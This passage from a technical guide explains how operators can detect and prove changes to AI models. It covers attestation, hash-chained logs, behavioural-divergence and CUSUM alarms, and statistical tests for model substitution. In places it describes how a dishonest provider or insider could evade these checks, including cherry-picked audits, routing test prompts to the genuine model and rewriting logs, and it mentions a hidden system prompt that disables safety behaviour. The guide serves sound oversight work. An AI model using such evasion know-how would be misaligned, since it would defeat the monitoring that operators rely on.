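The report proves that a genuine processor loaded a particular program and particular weights, but not that either is any good. The operator has to trust the chip maker, the verifier and whoever supplied the expected values. IETF's *RFC 9334*, a standard architecture for attestation, treats these as separate roles but lets one organisation hold several of them. If a provider both supplies the expected values and verifies the report, the operator is still largely trusting the provider. The server program should also be public, because the operator relies on it to hash the weights correctly.

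When weights are secret, Imamura points out that a hash shows only that "something with this digest" is running. That can be enough to enforce a ban on changes. If the firm tested a remote model in March and gets the same hash in September, the weights are the same, even though the firm has never seen them. To learn more about the weights, Imamura proposes running the audit itself in a protected area, which would link a test score to the hash. The prototype checks Python code and does not yet test language models. A provider could also run many audits and show customers only the good results, so the operator should specify which tests it requires.

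*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how customers could detect a provider substituting one model for another, concluded that protected hardware was the strongest defence. It shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware maker. The researchers ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with and without protection:

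| Measurement | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Milliseconds to first token | 1 | 65 | 71 | 9.2% |
| Milliseconds to first token | 64 | 68 | 79 | 16.2% |

A busy service would therefore lose little capacity, although each user would wait slightly longer for an answer to begin. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on the same type of processor, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. On ordinary processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. Because these slowdowns are small, the main obstacle is that providers have to set up the hardware, offer the reports and give customers a way to check the hashes.

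The hardware can also fail to protect the report, since anyone who extracts a processor's signing key can forge one. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted these keys from current processors by tapping the connection to memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, so an operator has more reason to trust a report from a neutral company's data centre than one from a machine in the provider's own building.

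Attestation can also miss changes made after startup. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash for every later answer. If the program changed the weights in memory, the hash would no longer match them. The operator therefore needs to know that the measured program contains no code for changing the weights. *AttestLLM* (2025), which covers models on users' own devices, instead rechecks a few randomly chosen layers at intervals while the model runs, and stops the application if a check gets no response in time.

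Random checks are more likely to catch changes that affect more of a model. Suppose a checker hashes four of a model's 32 layers, chosen at random, every minute. The first check will catch training that alters every layer. If only one layer is edited, each check has a 1 in 8 chance of catching the change, and the chance of catching it within ten checks is 74%.

### Learned state outside the measured files

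Software can learn without changing the files covered by a signed manifest or anything the protected system measures for attestation. In the office suite, reply_model.onnx could have a valid signature while the mail filter, working from a database in the user's profile, blocks a message it delivered yesterday. A remote assistant could produce a correct attestation report for its weights and then add six months of stored notes to every request. Imamura describes the same problem with ordinary code, where an installed library can change without any change to the application that uses it.

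The operator can extend the measurement to some of this state. Linux can log a hash of each file the system opens, and the *Trusted Model Environment* design includes the system prompt in a signed proof for each answer. But a database that is supposed to change won't keep matching an approved hash. The operator can make the database read-only, restore an approved copy at each start, or let it change and record the changes. Measurement also covers only the state somebody thought to include, so the operator should finish its inventory before it writes the ban.

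### What a ban costs

It is safer to freeze only the model and keep patching the software around it, because a ban that freezes the whole product also stops security fixes. The rules for checking a Linux log can accept a range of library versions, or reject versions with known flaws, while requiring one exact hash for the weights. The operator should run the canary set after each patch, because a new library can change the answers slightly even with the same weights.

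Protected processors also need patches. When somebody finds a serious flaw, the chip maker can revoke the old firmware, and attestation reports from unpatched machines then fail verification. An operator who froze the firmware along with the model would eventually lose the attestation meant to enforce the ban.

Frozen models also go out of date. Suppose new wording causes a frozen spam filter to miss an extra 1% of spam for each month since its last training. If the firm replaces the filter once a year, it misses an extra 6% on average. If the firm replaces it every three months, the average is 1.5%. Testing that delays each release by a month raises that average to 2.5%, which is still less than half the average with yearly replacement.

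Providers retire even the snapshots that operators have pinned, so a remote model can disappear before the operator is ready. Another host may keep the model longer. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service, and kept one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere had retired it. The operator should repeat its tests before switching to another host. It can keep its own copy of an open model indefinitely, but then it has to maintain the software itself.

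Staged releases reduce these costs without giving up control. When the office suite's provider announces a new reply model, the firm could:

1. Install it on a test machine, run the canary set and the other approval tests, and record the hashes.
2. Give it to 20 of the firm's 400 employees for a week.
3. Sign it with the firm's own key and release it to everyone.
4. Keep the previous version, with its learned state, for 90 days.

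The trial group can find problems that the tests missed. If each of the 20 employees sees 30 suggested replies a day, the group sees 3,000 in a working week. A fault that affects one reply in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that week, although somebody still has to notice and report it. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has a 3% chance. Security fixes can skip the trial week, but not the comparison of hashes or the canary set.

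If testing each release takes staff three working days, monthly releases require 36 days of work a year and quarterly ones require 12. The firm can decide how often to release by comparing that work with the harm from an ageing model. It should also make sure that the provider will support each version until the next one is ready.

### A sample clause and its checks

The following terms would suit the office suite, with one added for any remote model it uses. A lawyer would need to adapt them.

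| Term | Control that checks it |
|---|---|
| The provider will not change the weights, anything else the system has learned, or any setting that affects its answers, except in a release the operator has approved or as agreed below. | The launcher compares file hashes at every start. A canary set looks for changes in the answers, including those of remote components. |
| The provider will list every place where the system stores what it learns. The search index may grow, and the mail filter may learn within the agreed limits. | The operator compares a used copy with an idle one, restores old files to find unlisted state, and checks the filter's numbers against the limits. |
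| The provider will not train any model on the operator's data. | An enterprise policy sets the opt-out, and a firewall blocks uploads. For data that a remote service needs, the operator has only the provider's word and records. |
| The provider will give 30 days' notice of each release, with its version name, its date and a description of the changes. | The operator matches every new hash or model name to a notice. |
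| The provider may install a security fix sooner if it changes nothing else and the provider reports it the same day. | The hash of the weights stays the same, and the operator runs the canary set after the fix. |
| The operator may test the system at any time and show the results to auditors and regulators. | The operator runs tests on a schedule and records any that the provider blocks. |
| For 90 days after a release, the provider will help restore the previous version and its learned state within one working day. | The operator rehearses a rollback once a year and checks that the old hashes and answers return. |
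| A remote service will run the exact version requested or return an error. | The operator's software checks the model name in each response, and a content hash or an attestation report where the service offers one. |

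## What to log so that adaptation shows

The sample contract lets the office suite's mail filter learn within agreed limits, so the firm needs a record of what the filter learns. An operator that bans all learning needs the same record to show that the ban held. Ordinary logs rarely provide it, because engineers set them up to show whether a program is running properly, and a program usually runs just as well after it has learned something.

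### What ordinary monitoring misses

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from a book on running large services, recommends measuring how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the machines are to full capacity. All four could stay steady while the simple spam filter described earlier changed its behaviour, delivering the invoice message before the recipient's click and blocking it afterwards. Both decisions take the same time, and neither produces an error message. The chapter does count wrong content as an error, but notes that only a test of the whole system, from request to answer, can detect it.

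The measurements can improve while the answers get worse. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding assistant, because some users faced very long delays. Users then complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had announced the change inside the product, but a customer who watched only a dashboard would probably have seen shorter delays and concluded that the service was improving.

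Standard logs for AI services contain a little more. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, lists fields for errors, token counts, temperature, the model requested and the model named in the response. It also lists a "system fingerprint", a code from OpenAI that is meant to track changes in the environment around the model. It has no field for a hash of the weights or of any learned state. OpenTelemetry has since moved its generative AI fields to a separate repository, so operators should check the current version.

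Google's *Monitoring*, from a companion book, comes closer to what an operator needs. It recommends recording the program's version, its startup options and the version of any configuration it receives while running. For software that learns, the learned state should also be recorded, because it can change too.

### One record for decisions and another for changes

The operator should log every decision the system makes and every change to the system. The table shows what each record should contain, with examples from one employee's copy of the mail filter.

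| Record | What to log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Time | Friday, 09:12:05 UTC |
| | Version or hash of the model and program | Version 4.2.1 |
| | Settings that affect the result | Blocking threshold 0.50 |
| | Hash of any learned state | 7c1e, computed from mail_filter.db |
| | Result, with a reference to the input | Message m-3310 scored 0.46 and was delivered |
| Each change | Time | Friday, 09:14:40 UTC |
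| | Old and new hash | 7c1e, then b92d |
| | Data used | Spam report r-88, with its hash |
| | Who or what approved it | Learning rule 2, which the IT manager approved in March |
| | Behavioural divergence | 0.007 from the previous state, 0.018 from the approved baseline |

Approval is the field most often missing from technical logs. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version, prompt and settings were live, and who had approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and emails. The researchers propose recording human approvals in the same log as technical events. When software changes itself, nobody approves the individual change, so the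 log should name the rule that allowed it and the person who approved the rule.

A dated log of changes shows which version made a decision only if every user has the same version at the same moment. Each employee has a different copy of the mail filter, and a remote service may run several configurations at once. On 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company had no clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes. Unlike a dated list of changes, a server identifier in each decision record could have shown which answers came from the wrong servers.

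Because a filter can learn in memory, the hash must also cover the state that the program is using. The operator should ask the provider for a function that exports this state. Without one, the operator can only hash the file at intervals, and each decision record should include the time of the latest hash.

An operator cannot hash anything on a remote provider's machines, but it can log the model name, prompt and settings it sent, and the model name and any fingerprint in the response.

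### How to measure a change in behaviour

A hash shows that something changed but not how much. One altered digit produces a new hash, and so does a complete retraining. To measure the size of a change, the operator runs a canary set before and after it and compares the probabilities. Nagaraj defines behavioural divergence like this:

d(t) = Σᵢ Σ p(y | xᵢ) · ln[ p(y | xᵢ) / q(y | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is one input in the canary set, such as a test message, y is a possible output, such as "spam" or "not spam", and ln is the natural logarithm. The model gave y probability p(y | xᵢ) before the change, at step t − 1, and q(y | xᵢ) after it, at step t. The inner sum runs over all the possible outputs for one input, and the outer sum, Σᵢ, runs over all the inputs. The result, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if no probability changed and positive otherwise.

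Suppose the canary set for the simple spam filter contains two messages, one with the word "invoice" and one without. After a single spam report, the invoice message's probability of being spam rises from 0.450 to 0.587, so its probability of being genuine falls from 0.550 to 0.413. Its contribution is:

0.450 · ln(0.450 / 0.587) + 0.550 · ln(0.550 / 0.413) ≈ 0.038

The other message's probability of being spam rises from 0.269 to 0.326, which contributes about 0.008. The average is 0.023 per message. Nagaraj sums the contributions without averaging them, but an average lets the operator enlarge the canary set later without choosing new limits, so the office suite examples below use averages. The suite's mail filter has many more word weights than this one, so a single report changes its answers less.

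A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the operator can instead give it fixed pieces of text and compare the probabilities of the next token after each. For services that hide these probabilities, operators need other tests, which the next section covers.

Behavioural divergence can detect a change only if the change affects the system's outputs on the canary inputs. Nagaraj recommends choosing inputs that cover the main ways real inputs vary, with extra ones from high-risk cases. For a law firm's mail filter, the high-risk cases might include court notices and messages from new clients. The firm and its validator should agree on the set when they approve the system, and both should keep a copy. A larger set covers more but takes longer to run after each change.

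An operator who compares only the probabilities can also miss a change in how the program uses them, such as a new threshold in the X-ray tool. The operator should log the threshold and compare the final decisions too.

### Why the distance between weights is a poor substitute

Measuring how far the weights have moved would be simpler, because it doesn't require running any test inputs. Nagaraj compared the two measures in a simulation. Like all the simulations described here, it used 80 canary inputs and a classifier with only 24 parameters and three possible outputs. A large language model has billions of parameters. The results show that the formulas behave as intended on a toy model, but an operator can't use these results to set limits for a real one.

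In a simulation, Nagaraj moved a model's weights the same distance in two directions and measured how far the outputs diverged each time. Moving the weights in the direction that raised the loss fastest changed the outputs about 2.3 times as much as moving them at right angles to it. The ratio stayed between 2.28 and 2.39 at all four distances tested. An auditor who measured only distance would have treated the two changes as equal. Nagaraj warns that the exact ratio depends on the setup, and writes elsewhere in the paper that the gap could be an order of magnitude, which is more than this simulation found.

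In the same simulation, moving the model by 0.1 in the direction that raised the loss fastest produced a divergence of 0.0194. Moving it ten times as far, by 1.0, produced a divergence of 2.004, about 100 times as large. For small changes, divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so several small steps in one direction can produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of the divergences from each step.

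### Logging only when behaviour moves

A model that trains continuously may take thousands of steps a day, and logging each one in full would make the important entries hard to find. Nagaraj proposes writing an entry only when the divergence since the last entry passes a threshold. Entries then become more frequent when the model changes faster and stop when it stops changing.

In the simulation, three versions of the small classifier ran for 500 steps with a threshold of 0.005:

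| Model | Learning rate | Log entries | Average gap between entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0 | None |
| Slow | 0.005 | 29 | 16.9 steps |
| Fast | 0.05 | 128 | 3.9 steps |

The fast model had ten times the learning rate of the slow one, and more random noise, but produced only 4.4 times as many entries. An operator can therefore use the number of entries to tell that a model is adapting faster, but should not use it to estimate the learning rate.

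The paper gives two ways to measure divergence since the last entry. The operator can add up the divergence of each step or compare the current model directly with the one at the last entry. Suppose a model takes three steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.001. The sum is 0.003, which is below the threshold of 0.005, but the direct comparison gives about 0.009, because the model has moved three times as far and divergence grows with the square of the distance. If a model moves back and forth instead, the sum keeps rising while the model stays close to where it started. The direct comparison is usually better for deciding when to log, because it measures how different the answers have become.

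Logging by threshold saves storage but not much computation, since the operator still has to run the canary set to check whether the model has crossed the threshold. That takes almost no time for a mail filter. For a large language model, running it after every training step could take a lot of computation, so an operator might run it once an hour and accept that the log can date a change only to within an hour.

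Logging only changes above a threshold also leaves gaps. A decision made between two entries carries a state hash that appears in neither, so an investigator can place it between two known versions but can't identify the exact change behind it. A mail filter that learns a few times a day should log every change. Thresholds make more sense for models that change too often for anyone to read the full list.

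An empty log is also ambiguous, because a crashed logger writes nothing either. Amazon's cloud service AWS addresses this in CloudTrail, its log of customers' activity, by delivering a summary file called a digest every hour, even if there was no activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. An operator can do the same with a short daily entry containing the current hash and the canary test result. If an entry is missing, somebody should check the logger.

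### An alarm for changes that add up

An alarm that looks at one change at a time will miss a run of changes that are each slightly larger than normal. Nagaraj uses a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to catch them. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to detect when a language model becomes confident of an answer, traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. The running total is:

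C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + d(t) − k)

C(t), the total after change t, starts at zero. The latest divergence is d(t), and k is an allowance for normal change. A divergence above k raises the total and one below k lowers it, but the total never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen level.

Suppose the firm sets k at 0.002 and the alarm at 0.01 for an employee's mail filter. Five spam reports then change the filter by increasing amounts:

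| Change | Divergence d(t) | Calculation | Total C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 + 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0 + 0.002 − 0.002 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0 + 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.003 + 0.006 − 0.002 = 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 + 0.007 − 0.002 = 0.012 | 0.012 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth change. An alarm set for any single divergence of 0.01 or more would not have gone off for any of the five.

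To choose k, the operator needs to know how much the system normally changes and what increase would matter. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the standard rule, which is to set k halfway between the normal average and the level to be detected. If the filter's changes normally average 0.001 and the firm wants to catch a rise to 0.003, k should be 0.002. A smaller k would detect small increases better but large ones more slowly. The standard design tables assume that measurements vary evenly around their average, but divergences are never negative and are occasionally very large. The firm should therefore treat the result as a starting point and test it on its own records.

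The alarm level determines how long the operator waits for a real alarm and how often it gets a false one. Statisticians measure both with the average run length, the number of measurements expected before an alarm. SAS, the statistical software company, advises making this long when the process is normal and short when it has shifted. Nagaraj suggests a first alarm level that triggers a day of testing, with about 250 business days between false alarms, and a higher level at which a person must approve the change. The firm can replay several months of normal divergences and raise the first level until false alarms become that rare.

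That choice assumes one model, but the firm has 400 employees, each with a separate filter. If each filter gives one false alarm every 250 working days, the firm will get an average of 1.6 a day. Google warns that people who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. The firm should set a higher level for individual filters, or send most alarms to a weekly report and interrupt somebody only when many filters change at once.

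In Nagaraj's simulation, k was about 0.000048, higher than 95% of the divergences during normal adaptation, and the alarm level was 0.005. The alarm never went off in 150 normal runs of 5,000 steps each. When a constant drift began at step 50, the alarm went off seven steps later for the smallest drift, one step later for a medium one and immediately for the largest. These results are encouraging, but the normal data came from the same simple simulation used to set the limits. Busy Mondays, holidays and new customers can all change how much real software learns.

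### Slow drift that the alarm cannot see

CUSUM ignores changes smaller than k, however many there are. Suppose the mail filter changes ten times, always in the same direction and with a divergence of 0.001 each time. Each change would lower the total by 0.001, but the total is already zero and can't go lower, so the alarm never goes off. After the tenth change, the filter is ten times as far from its approved state as it was after the first. Because divergence grows with the square of the distance, the divergence from the baseline is roughly 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, which is ten times the alarm level.

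The ten divergences add up to only 0.01. Nagaraj logs such a sum but describes it as a measure of activity, because it can be larger or smaller than the real distance from the approved model.

The operator therefore also has to compare each new state directly with the approved baseline. With a separate limit of 0.02 for that comparison, an alarm would go off at the fifth of the ten changes, when the divergence from the baseline reaches about 0.025. The comparison adds little work because the operator can store the approved model's probabilities for the canary set once and reuse them, without keeping the old model running.

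When the firm approves a new release, it will want to use that release as the new baseline. It should also keep the original baseline to catch drift across releases. Changes can be too small to show up in logs, so somebody still needs to inspect the system directly from time to time.

### Making the log hard to rewrite

A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. A hash chain makes editing visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, the idea goes back to work by Haber and Stornetta on timestamps for documents. Nagaraj applies it to a model's weights:

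h(0) = H(W(0))

h(t) = H( W(t) ‖ h(t−1) ‖ H(B(t)) )

H is the hash function, W(t) is the set of weights at step t, B(t) is the data that produced the change, and ‖ means joining the pieces before hashing. Because h(t) depends on h(t−1), changing an old state changes its hash and every later one. Nagaraj built a ten-step chain, altered the weights at step 3 by 0.01 and recalculated. Every hash from step 3 to step 10 changed.

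This chain covers the weights and the data, but not the approver's name or the measured divergence, so somebody could edit those without changing any hash. The open-source library from Ojewale and colleagues computes each hash from the whole log entry and the previous hash, which makes an edit to any field detectable. If an operator uses this method and includes the hash of the learned state in each entry, they can detect changes to both the state and the log.

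Neither method is enough if one person controls the whole log. That person can change an old entry and recalculate all the later hashes, and the chain will still pass every check. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Nagaraj's altered chain was detectable only because the original final hash was available to compare it with. The operator therefore has to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as its auditor.

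*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several services that could do this job. A trusted timestamping service signs a hash together with the time it arrived. A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but not delete from. Some organisations use a shared ledger or a blockchain. All of these receive only the hash, so the original log can stay private.

The operator should choose how often to lodge the hash based on how much history it is willing to risk losing. If it lodges one every day at 17:00, an insider can rewrite at most one day's entries without contradicting a lodged hash, whereas monthly lodging would let an insider rewrite a whole month.

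The operator should keep the outside copy, getting the latest hash from the provider every day and storing it where the provider can't change it. AWS's CloudTrail signs its hourly digests and includes the previous digest's signature in each one, which AWS says lets customers check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this protection relies on trusting AWS, so it fails if AWS is a party to the dispute. The same is true when a software provider keeps the only record of what its product learned.

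Checking one entry in a simple chain means recalculating every hash from that entry to the next lodged one. A Merkle tree makes this faster for very large logs by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events in which a proof is only 3 KB. The firm's mail filters produce too few changes to need a Merkle tree.

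A hash chain protects an entry only after the program has written it. If the program records the wrong approver or never logs a change, the chain will not reveal the mistake. The operator can look for missing entries by checking that each new state hash in the decision log also appears in the change log.

### A sample log

The following entries come from one employee's mail filter on the Friday when the CUSUM total reached 0.012. Each hash is shortened to four characters instead of the usual 64. Every entry also contains the program version, 4.2.1 throughout.

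| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Learned state | Details | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 09:12:05 | Decision | 7c1e | Message m-3310; score 0.46; threshold 0.50; delivered | a310 | 4fd2 |
| 1042 | 09:14:40 | Change | 7c1e to b92d | Data: spam report r-88, hash 51fa; approved by learning rule 2; divergence 0.007; CUSUM 0.012; divergence from baseline 0.018 | 4fd2 | 09be |
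| 1043 | 09:14:41 | Alarm | b92d | CUSUM above 0.01; learning paused; copies of both states saved | 09be | e671 |
| 1044 | 09:20:11 | Decision | b92d | Message m-3312; score 0.53; threshold 0.50; blocked | e671 | 2c58 |
| 1045 | 17:00:00 | Hash lodged | b92d | Hash 2c58 sent to the timestamping service | 2c58 | d90f |

If the sender of message m-3312 complains, the firm can see that the filter blocked the message six minutes after a change, under the same threshold as before. It can then run the message through the saved copy of state 7c1e to find out whether the old filter would have delivered it. Without that copy, the hash 7c1e would still identify the old filter, but nobody could rebuild the filter from it.

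Suppose somebody changes the divergence in entry 1042 from 0.007 to 0.002 to hide the alarm. The entry's hash is no longer 09be, so it doesn't match the hash stored in entry 1043. If the same person recalculates the later hashes, entry 1044 no longer has the hash 2c58, which the timestamping service has already signed.

### How long to keep the logs

The decision log grows much faster than the change log. If each of the firm's 400 employees receives 50 messages on a working day, the filters make 20,000 decisions. At 500 bytes each, that is 10 MB a day, or 2.5 GB over 250 working days. If each employee reports one message a day and each change entry takes 1 KB, the change log grows by 100 MB a year. The firm can easily keep the change log for as long as it uses the software, and afterwards for as long as anyone could dispute a decision. It can delete decision records sooner, subject to the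 legal minimum described earlier.

Saved copies of the learned state need more space. If each filter takes up 1 MB and the firm saves all 400 every working day, it will need 100 GB a year. The firm could instead save a filter when it approves it, when the filter's divergence passes a threshold and when an alarm goes off. When somebody complains, the firm should also save the live version before the program learns from the complaint.

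Google advises keeping monitoring data for at least several months, and says summaries are enough for studying long-term growth. Summaries are less useful for investigating a particular decision, because an average divergence for March doesn't show which model state blocked a message on the 12th. Before deleting detailed records, the firm should check that no open complaint depends on them.

### Personal data in the logs

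Decision logs can contain the private messages that the decisions were about. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and answers out of its standard records unless the developer opts in, and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing hashes or redacted summaries in the main log, with references to fuller records under stricter access controls. The sample log likewise refers to message m-3312 without including its text.

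Hashing doesn't always make data anonymous. If a log contains the hash of an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The operator can prevent this with a keyed hash, which combines the data with a secret number, the key, before hashing. The operator should store the key separately from the log.

Keeping personal data outside the chain also lets the firm delete it. Suppose an employee asks the firm to erase spam report r-88. If entry 1042 contained the report, removing it would break the chain. Because the entry contains only a reference and a keyed hash, the firm can delete the report and the chain still passes its checks. After that, auditors can no longer examine the data that caused the change. Deleting the report also does not undo its effect on the filter's weights, which the firm has to deal with separately.

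Stricter privacy can make problems harder to investigate. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic's own limits on access to users' conversations kept engineers from examining some of the answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Canary sets avoid part of this problem because a firm that writes its own test messages can keep every score indefinitely and show the scores to any auditor without exposing a customer or an employee.

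A log of what a model learns can also be used to monitor employees. The mail filter's change log shows when each employee reported a message, and a manager could use it to check who was at their desk. The firm should replace names with codes, restrict access to the list that matches codes to names, and record each time somebody reads the log.

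## Testing a remote model for change through its answers

An operator can check a remote model, whose weights it can't hash, by sending it the same questions every day and comparing the answers. Comparing one answer from each day proves little, because an unchanged model may answer the same question in several ways. The operator has to collect many answers at two different times and test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

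### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the program around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of zero, the program takes that token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but often it doesn't.

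The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A server answers many customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may add numbers in a different order when the size or shape of the batch changes. The same batch can give exactly the same result every time, but a customer cannot choose which other requests share it. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab names the varying load on the server as the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers.

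These errors are tiny, but they can swap the top two tokens when their scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The rest of the answer may then differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several processors and models and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would solve the problem, but only the provider can install it.

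### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a firm uses one of its canaries to ask a remote assistant whether an ambiguous message is a complaint. For months, the answers have split evenly between "yes" and "no", but today 18 out of 20 are "yes".

If the split were still even, all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of 20 answers would be equally likely. Of these, 190 contain exactly 18 "yes" answers, 20 contain 19, and one contains 20, for a total of 211. If the firm would have been just as surprised by 18 or more "no" answers, those sequences count too, which doubles the total to 422. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, is then 422 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0004.

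The calculation assumes that the firm knows the old split. If the firm has only a sample of 20 earlier answers, 10 of them "yes", it must compare that sample with the new 18 of 20, and the p-value rises to 0.014. The firm therefore needs many more answers for its baseline than for each later test.

Early attempts to track change used whole benchmarks. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large shifts in ChatGPT's accuracy and formatting over several months, but they were comparing versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The four methods below are cheaper or need fewer questions.

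### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues developed Model Equality Testing for the audit of 31 Llama services described earlier. The test needs only the text of the answers. The operator can use it to compare a service with a trusted copy of the model or with the same service at an earlier date.

The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets:

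MMD = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new)

S is the average similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. The researchers measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero.

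For example, a model might answer a yes-or-no prompt with five "yes" and five "no" in March, then nine "yes" and one "no" in September. A pair of March answers matches 44% of the time, a pair of September answers matches 80% of the time, and a March answer matches a September one 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.44 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24.

To find out whether 0.24 is unusual, the operator runs a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling all 20 answers into two random sets of ten and recalculating the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD of at least 0.24. Here it is 14%, so ten answers per set to one prompt are not enough to show a change. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers each.

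In simulations, the test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real change, of 77.4%. The simulated changes included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test also usually detected extra training on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

The test is weaker when it has to compare characters, as it does with most services. It then detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate, though it detected a 4-bit version every time. Results also depend on the prompts. Several Llama services passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming questions or general instructions.

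Formatting can distort the test's results. One host omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the test flagged the host every time. After researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

An audit of the most expensive service cost between $0.14 and $0.93 at 2024 prices, depending on the prompts. That is cheap for an occasional check, but the cost of hourly checks adds up.

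### The rank-based uniformity test

An operator that has its own copy of the model can learn more from each answer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once and compare the answer with 100 from the trusted copy:

1. The copy scores all 101 answers. For each token, it lists every possible token from most to least likely and notes the position of the one used. The score is the average logarithm of those positions, so an answer made entirely of the likeliest tokens scores zero.
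2. The auditor finds what share of the copy's 100 answers scored lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. This share is the answer's rank.
3. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts and tests whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's answers, so the ranks should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

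ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest rank. With only four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be near 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% cut-off of roughly 0.46. Such high ranks would mean that the service is producing tokens to which the copy assigns low probability.

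The test needs 100 requests to the service and 10,000 answers from the local copy. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which a provider would find hard to recognise as a test. This makes it harder for a dishonest provider to pass by sending suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests going to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt designed to switch off safety behaviour, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90. For 4-bit versions of three models, it was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was only 0.05, so the test flagged them about as often as it would flag an unchanged model.

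The test's main limit is that it needs a trusted copy of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has one for their closed models, so outsiders can use the test only on models whose weights are public. The researchers also didn't try the test against a provider that knows the method.

### Log probability tracking

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.60, an operator who sees only the answers would need thousands of them to notice.

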